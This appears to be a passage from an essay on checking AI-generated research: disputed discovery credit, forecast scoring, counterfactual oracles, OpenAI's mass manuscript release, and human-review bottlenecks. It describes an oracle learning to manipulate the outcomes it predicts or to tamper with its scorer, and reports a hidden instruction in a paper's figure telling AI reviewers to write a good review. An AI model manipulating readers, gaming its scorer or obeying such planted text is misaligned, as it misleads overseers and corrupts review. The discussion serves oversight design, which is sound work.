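Even a sound experiment doesn't show who or what came up with the idea. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced in September that the model had found a new biological system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked it to search a database of DNA sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these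 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing, also contains repeats.

Anthropic's scientists found in data from a 2022 experiment that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during a viral infection. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and saw small RNA molecules again. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that they have not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses these molecules. Nobody knows what the system does, and the evidence so far supports the discovery of a pattern but not of a gene-editing tool.

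Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken the work. He thought information from it might have reached the model in training, but found it more plausible that earlier knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used his work. Earlier research had identified the enzyme, so the claim of novelty is about the repeats.

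The best evidence for Claude's contribution is in the records of its work. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these records show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about one step, but the records begin with the scientists' request, so they can't show what Claude had learned in training or why the scientists chose this family of enzymes. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

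A more informative test would repeat the search using a model trained before Mestre shared anything, with a request written by people outside the field. One of Co-Scientist's trials came closer to this. Researchers asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in the laboratory but not yet published. In two days it produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their finding. The researchers had found the answer independently of the system, but they still chose the question and the background information.

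Someone who wants a gene-editing tool needs to know only whether the enzyme system works, but someone planning to run the same search on another family of enzymes also needs to know how much of the success depended on the experts.

### Scoring forecasts

Some claims need no laboratory, because later events settle them. Suppose a system gives a 90 per cent chance that the river will flood before March. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

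- if the river floods, (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if it doesn't, (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 per cent she expects 0.25, and if she claims certainty she expects 0.30. Without the squaring, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70 per cent and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do better by exaggerating.

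Scoring one forecast reveals little, because a river may fail to flood even when 90 per cent was the right forecast. Even twenty forecasts are too few to judge a system reliably. If it forecasts 90 per cent each time and that is the true chance, four or more of the twenty events will still fail to happen about 13 per cent of the time. If the true chance is only 80 per cent, two or fewer will fail to happen about 21 per cent of the time, making the system look well calibrated. These figures assume the events are unrelated, whereas twenty forecasts about neighbouring rivers in the same wet winter give little more evidence than one.

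The operator also has to wait to score some forecasts. A forecast that the composite support will stand for fifty years won't have its final score before the office decides whether to build it. If the system compares a composite support with a concrete one and the office builds only the composite, the forecast for the concrete one is never scored.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagine a company whose profit depends partly on what an oracle predicts, because investors and customers read the prediction. The actual profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If the company would have made 6 without a forecast, a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded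 for accuracy would therefore learn to predict 10.5, which would raise the profit to 10.5. A more capable oracle might find forecasts with much larger effects than a change in one company's profit.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the reward for influencing readers. It works as follows:

1. The operator asks about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
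2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. With some small probability, the answer is "erased", meaning that nobody ever sees it. The automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the operator switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where o is its answer and F is what happens. S is a score that rewards honest forecasts, such as minus the squared error, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if people read it. Manipulating readers can't raise the reward, because the reward is always zero when people read the answer. The oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

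Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on forecasts that people read, because the rule for profits set a company's profit 30 per cent above any forecast that was read.

Whether this gap matters depends on the question. When the office asks the oracle how many people a flood will kill, it wants the death toll expected without a warning, so that it can issue one. But investors can't use the design to learn what a company will earn once they have read the forecast.

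The oracle also doesn't work for questions that an automatic system can't score. It can forecast whether a named treatment will work, but only if people test that treatment on the occasions when the oracle's answer is erased. If they ask it to invent a treatment or design a bridge, nobody can run an ordinary trial of the treatment or build the bridge without reading the answer. A question about the next fifty years also delays the reward by fifty years.

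The method suits urgent questions poorly too, because the operator can't use an erased answer. Nor must the operator ask a second oracle the same question, since the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Training is also slow, because only erased answers are scored. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to receive 1,000 scores.

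Even for suitable questions, the design guards against manipulation but can't make up for missing knowledge, so an oracle that has never seen data on the resin will still guess. The design also works only if the automatic scorer is secure, because an oracle that could tamper with the scorer would have a reason to do so.

For some of the remaining questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an oracle that may only choose from a short list of safe answers. For example, it might pick the most promising of several research projects. The operator funds that project and, as a baseline, another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice does. But people read this oracle's answer, so it could still favour a project that will succeed mainly because the oracle named it.

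### When a wrong answer cannot be undone

Some proposals cannot be fully tested safely, because a full test would be the event people fear. One example is a genetic change designed to spread through all the wild mosquitoes on a continent, since nobody can recapture the insects once they are released.

Repeated trials can't provide enough assurance either. If the possible harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the operator should go ahead only if the chance of harm is below about one in 1,000. As with a sample of answers, she would need about 3,000 harmless trials to be 95 per cent confident that the chance is that low, and any one of those trials could cause the harm.

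She can test the proposal in part or on a small scale. Biologists could release the altered mosquitoes in a sealed cage and see whether the change spreads as predicted. If it doesn't, the theory behind it is wrong or incomplete. Even if it does, the test won't show what happens to the birds that eat the mosquitoes. Gottweis and colleagues likewise treat their cell tests as a quick check before more expensive studies. They warn that a drug can pass and still fail in patients, for instance because the body absorbs it poorly or because it has effects elsewhere in the body.

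When harm takes a long time to appear, people can try to speed up the process. Suppose the resin ages twice as fast for every 10 °C of extra warmth. Samples in a tank at 60 °C would then age 32 times as fast as in a river at 10 °C, so 19 months in the tank would stand for fifty years. But if the resin ages only 1.7 times as fast for every extra 10 °C, the same 19 months would stand for about 22 years. Heat might also cause damage that never happens in a cold river, or fail to cause damage that does, such as cracks from ice.

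Simulations can cover cases too dangerous to try, but they include only what someone put into them. They are more useful for finding out which unknowns matter. If the simulated support stands even when the resin loses 40 per cent of its strength, the office doesn't need to know whether the true loss is 2 or 20 per cent.

The office can also open the bridge in stages, first to pedestrians, then to cars and finally to lorries, with sensors in the support. This works if trouble appears early enough for people to stop. It fails if the resin holds for fifteen years and then gives way suddenly, because ten one-year stages would all go well. It also fails if people can't go back a stage, as with the mosquitoes.

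If no partial test can reveal the feared harm, the operator can still choose a different answer. The office could ask the system for a composite support that engineers can inspect and replace while the bridge stays up, or it could build the plain concrete column, since people have watched such columns age for more than a century. Either might cost more than the system's best design, and the office would never find out whether the system's best design was safe.

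## The supply of people and time for checking

Soaking resin samples, reading a formal statement and judging a debate all take people's time, and AI systems can now produce answers much faster than people can check them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of answers could overwhelm human oversight long before the answers become too difficult for experts. An operator who could check any one answer may then rely on thousands of unchecked ones.

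### Claims produced and claims checked

Kallel and El Louadi compare the rate at which a producer can make claims with the rate at which experts can check them. A producer with a budget *B* who spends *g* on each claim can make *B*/*g* claims. If each check takes *a* hours, experts with *H* hours can check *H*/*a* claims. Kallel and El Louadi report that OpenAI put the computing cost of its August release below $2,000 per problem. At $2,000 each, a budget of $200,000 a week pays for 100 claims a week.

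Suppose each of those claims takes five hours to check and the experts have 200 hours a week. They can check 40 a week, which leaves 60 unchecked. After a year 3,120 claims are waiting, and the same experts would need 78 weeks to clear them even if no new ones arrived.

The operator can hire more experts, make each check faster, or screen the claims with software before anyone reads them. In the table, the screen rejects 80 per cent of wrong claims and 5 per cent of right ones.

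| Change | Claims left for people | Checked per week | Unchecked per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 300 expert hours instead of 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2.5 hours per check instead of 5 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Screen, when half the claims are wrong | 57.5 | 40 | 17.5 |
| Screen, when a tenth are wrong | 87.5 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Screen, when half are wrong, and 300 hours | 57.5 | 57.5 | 0 |

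Halving the time per check helps as much as doubling the staff, but if the cost of producing a claim also halves, the same budget buys twice as many claims, 200 a week, which cancels the benefit. The screen saves less work as the system improves, because fewer claims are wrong. The claims that pass it are then safer to leave unchecked, because about 98 per cent of them are right, compared with 83 per cent when half the original claims were wrong.

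Kallel and El Louadi expect the cost per claim to keep falling while a and H stay roughly the same for some years. Few people can audit a claim about von Neumann algebras, and they aren't paid to do it and would otherwise be proving their own theorems. Experts in other fields can't easily replace them. If 40 of the 100 claims are in a field whose specialists have 20 hours a week, only four of those 40 get checked, even if many number theorists are free.

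This is too pessimistic about the time each check takes, which depends partly on the producer. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using shared definitions wherever they exist, so that auditors have fewer unfamiliar ones to read. The mathematicians who rewrote the unit distance proof saved time for everyone who read it afterwards. A producer can also make checking slower. Mathematicians shorten proofs by establishing a useful fact once and reusing it, but Aryal found that AI-written formal proofs achieve only 31 per cent of the shortening available, compared with 73 per cent in Mathlib. The extra length slows down a person who wants to understand the argument, though it has little effect on a kernel.

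The supply of hours is not completely fixed either, as the volunteers who checked the Riemann Hypothesis showed, though they presumably took that time from other work.

### What screening can catch

Some screening tools already find mistakes that other reviewers miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an automatic referee that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. OSVerify also found a major error in an AI-assisted proof, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro then repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, two other OpenAI products, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof.

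These cases don't show how often the tool misses mistakes or reports false ones. They do suggest that a screen should return a flawed paper to its producer instead of rejecting it. The main conclusions of all eleven preprints survived correction, so an operator who wanted to know only whether the theorems were true would have lost eleven good answers by rejecting the papers.

Screening also suits routine facts that reviewers once took for granted, such as whether a cited paper exists. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Software can look up a reference in seconds. But reviewers who leave the whole judgement to a language model give authors a way to cheat. The same article describes a paper that its publisher retracted because a figure contained an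 instruction for AI reviewers to write "a balanced but ultimately good review", in text too small and too well matched in colour to notice.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once on 6 October 2026, testing mathematicians' capacity to check them. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed one week for each group, checking the release would take one person about eight years of work.

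The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the revisions included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions. OpenAI thus withdrew or changed 17 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent of the release, within about a day. This is a minimum for the share with faults, since nobody could have read the whole release in that time.

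Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that experts found it. The second Infobae article, dated 29 November, still gives three withdrawals, but that count may not be current because the article draws mostly on October's reporting.

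It also says that about 42 per cent of the main results have proofs in Lean. If each manuscript counts as one main result, about 420 results still depend on human readers or further formalisation. A Lean file in the release doesn't always cover the main theorem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists four or five groups, depending on how one is classified, whose Lean code appeared to cover only companion results or supporting lemmas.

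Many complaints were about how hard the papers were to read, whether or not they were correct. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed even by the list of abstracts, which was about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, considered seven of them relevant, and found that only one had a Lean check.

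Opinions of the content were more mixed. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before. Andrew Sutherland, who had not yet checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be right or repairable but expected some serious errors in the proofs without Lean checks.

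OpenAI said it wanted to "push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics". It described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors. There is a reasonable case for releasing research this way, since specialists can start using a correct result months or years before a journal would publish it, and everyone else can ignore the release.

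But specialists can't tell which manuscripts to ignore until they have spent time on them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have delayed some results but spared readers much of the sorting. OpenAI has since promised workshops, conferences and better explanations in future releases. Lee asks who should make sense of the papers already published. So far, the people who open them have mostly had to do that themselves.

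### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI handled another result the opposite way. On 26 October it announced that a model had taken a large step on a problem about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, or "exists", and that it has a mass gap, which roughly means it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part, not the mass gap.

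OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists and initially kept it from everyone else. Троицкий вариант's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names them as the Nobel laureate David Gross, who led the group, and Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. According to Hindustan Times, they wanted to be convinced that the proof was right before releasing it. A group of mathematicians formed in September to advise OpenAI on publishing such results called for the proof's immediate release, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical blog post.

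On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. This division of work between people and software was sensible, but it still required some of the best-qualified people in the field. If all five worked half-time for the two weeks after the announcement, they spent 200 hours on one claim, which is as long as the experts in the earlier example had for a week's 100 claims.

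The argument continued after their verdict. The official description of the problem, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. Such a proof shows that a series of finer and finer approximations has some limit, but doesn't show enough about what the limit is like. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another critical post, objects that OpenAI proved only weak existence. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". Both may be right, since a result can be a major advance without meeting the prize's conditions.

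By late November the committee had released the manuscript too, acknowledging the controversy over keeping it secret. The manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and a theory with a larger set of symmetries. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile account of the release, calls the committee's assessments of these two parts highly incomplete. If so, a month was not enough for five eminent physicists to assess the whole manuscript.

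The committee defended the delay by saying it had a responsibility to check such an important claim before distributing it. This is a good reason to hold back a proof, but OpenAI had already announced the result, so sceptics could not read the argument for it. The delay would have done less harm if OpenAI had also waited to announce the result.

### Software and the understanding of its authors

Software companies face a similar shortage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

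Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that they were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Code from accounts that run many AI agents received far fewer comments. This suggests that each line gets less human attention, but it doesn't show that the code has more mistakes, because simple or repetitive code may need less discussion.

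Relying on AI may also reduce the number of people able to review. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left them with a weaker understanding of the concepts and made them worse at reading code and finding bugs, with no significant gain in efficiency on average. If this happens generally, a company could keep the same number of reviewers and still lose checking capacity, because each check would take longer or catch less.

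Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. An audit has four stages:

1. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. The people who directed the work explain it in a meeting without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis.
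3. The auditor grades their understanding. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each part of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and they must be familiar with the findings. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.
4. If they fail, they stop developing the work and any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's permission to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

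Contributors can appeal against a grade. The auditors check only a sample, so the amount of work is modest. If people didn't understand a fifth of the contributions and the auditors picked ten at random, they would have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one that wasn't understood. The prospect of an audit might also make people more careful with work that no auditor ever sees. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and trusted automation less.

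An audit can't guarantee that the work is right, since people can understand a design well and still overlook a flaw in it, as the engineer overlooked scour. But it makes it harder for someone to approve work they haven't understood. The main drawback is delay, because a team that must understand everything it accepts can't accept code as fast as AI agents write it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published rules for leading AI companies that make continued development depend on such understanding.

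### Who does the work

When a producer publishes an unreadable proof, every interested reader has to work it out separately. Suppose a readable version takes 40 hours to write and cuts each reader's time from five hours to one. Writing it then saves time overall if more than ten people read it. Only the producer can write it before the first reader starts, so that every reader benefits, but the producer has little reason to do so if the readers work for free.

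Requiring the producer to pay for a readable version, or for the check itself, would also slow the flow of claims. Kallel and El Louadi observe that the supply of claims used to grow and shrink with the supply of readers, because the same group of people made the claims and read them. If OpenAI had to pay an expert to spend five hours reading each result before publishing it, it could not publish faster than experts could read. The experts would need to be independent, since a company chooses whom it pays and would prefer reviewers who approve. A readable version can also mislead if it describes a different argument from the one the computer checked, as in the Navier–Stokes case. Buzzard told the Royal Society meeting that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

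Disclosure takes less work. Kallel and El Louadi want producers to report how many problems they tried and abandoned, how they chose which results to publish, what the computing cost including failures, and who read the formal statements. OpenAI's October release gave the number of problems and estimates of the computing used, but not the prompts. Sutherland asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

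Kallel and El Louadi also suggest labelling each result with one of four levels:

- a computer has checked the proof
- a computer has checked it, and the producer has separated out the statements for others to audit
- a named expert has audited the statement
- a named expert has audited it, and someone has argued in print that it matches the original question

Kallel and El Louadi place the August results at the second level and the unit distance result, in effect, at the fourth. The labels would not add any checking, but they would let readers find the most thoroughly checked results first and see where nobody has done the checking yet. Kallel and El Louadi also want journals to name and credit the person who reads the formal statement, and institutions to pay for that reading where they can.

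Mathematicians have collectively asked for similar changes. A working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, give complete references, supply formal proofs where feasible and remain responsible for errors. It suggests that professional bodies require either human descriptions of central arguments that AI produced or external review before submission, and it states that press releases can't replace peer review. The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* counted 37 signatories on the first day, and there were 4,445 by 24 November.

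The declaration is voluntary, and some of its demands would take more of the same experts' time. Peer review of every AI-generated result would lengthen the queue unless producers wrote clearer papers or submitted fewer of them. Some experts may also decline to help. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, says he tries to avoid reading AI-generated text. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Such refusals may pressure companies to change, but meanwhile they reduce the hours available for checking.

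Registries could prevent people from repeating each other's work. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, launched in August 2026. If ten research groups each spend five hours checking the statement of a theorem they want to use, the total is 50 hours, whereas one recorded check by a specialist they all trust would take five. Any mistake the specialist made would then affect all ten groups, so having a second person check the most widely used theorems would be worth the extra time.

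### The temptation to skip the check

Operators may decide that a check costs more than it is worth. Suppose 2 per cent of a system's answers are wrong, and a $500 check catches 60 per cent of those errors. The check prevents an error 1.2 per cent of the time, so it pays for itself only if a wrong answer would cost more than about $42,000. If the system improves and only 0.2 per cent of its answers are wrong, that threshold rises to about $417,000.

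This calculation is sound if the operator knows the error rate and bears all the losses from an error. Often neither condition holds. She may have measured the error rate on easier questions, and her budget doesn't include the harm to people who would be on the bridge if it fell. An operator who counts only her own losses will skip checks that everyone else would want her to make.

Delay adds to the pressure to let systems act without human approval. If a company's system recommends 1,000 price changes a day and a person takes six minutes to approve each one, the approvals take 100 hours of work a day, enough for about a dozen full-time staff. A competitor that lets its system change prices directly saves their wages and responds within seconds.

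The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* generalises this, arguing that systems that act will outcompete those that only answer. It adds that being able to act helps a system think and learn, because the system can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. An operator who makes the system ask a person for every piece of data may therefore get worse answers as well as slower ones.

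Some AI companies are already giving their systems more freedom to act. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, moving towards the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues summarise the third stage as one where people step in only for exceptions, and the fourth as one where Claude starts most of the AI agents itself.

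One reply is that operators can reserve careful checking for the answers that could do serious harm. If 20 of a week's 1,000 answers could, and each takes ten hours to check, the same 200 expert hours are enough to check them all. The company can let its system set prices and still have a person examine any change to its factory's safety controls. Checking then slows only the few decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

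This answers much of the economic argument, but someone has to sort the answers first. If the sorting misses one serious answer in ten, two a week go through unchecked, or about a hundred a year. If the system does the sorting, the operator is trusting it with the decision that the checks were meant to protect. She can reduce this problem by sorting answers by how people will use them, which she knows, instead of by how risky they look. For instance, an engineer could check everything that has to carry a load or that people can't easily undo.

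Mistakes in many harmless-looking answers can also add up to a serious problem. If the roads office accepts the same faulty bolt specification for 500 bus shelters because each shelter seems unimportant, it may have to replace them all. Checking a small random sample of the minor answers would give the office a chance to catch the fault early, but an engineer needs time for this that isn't already promised to the bridge.
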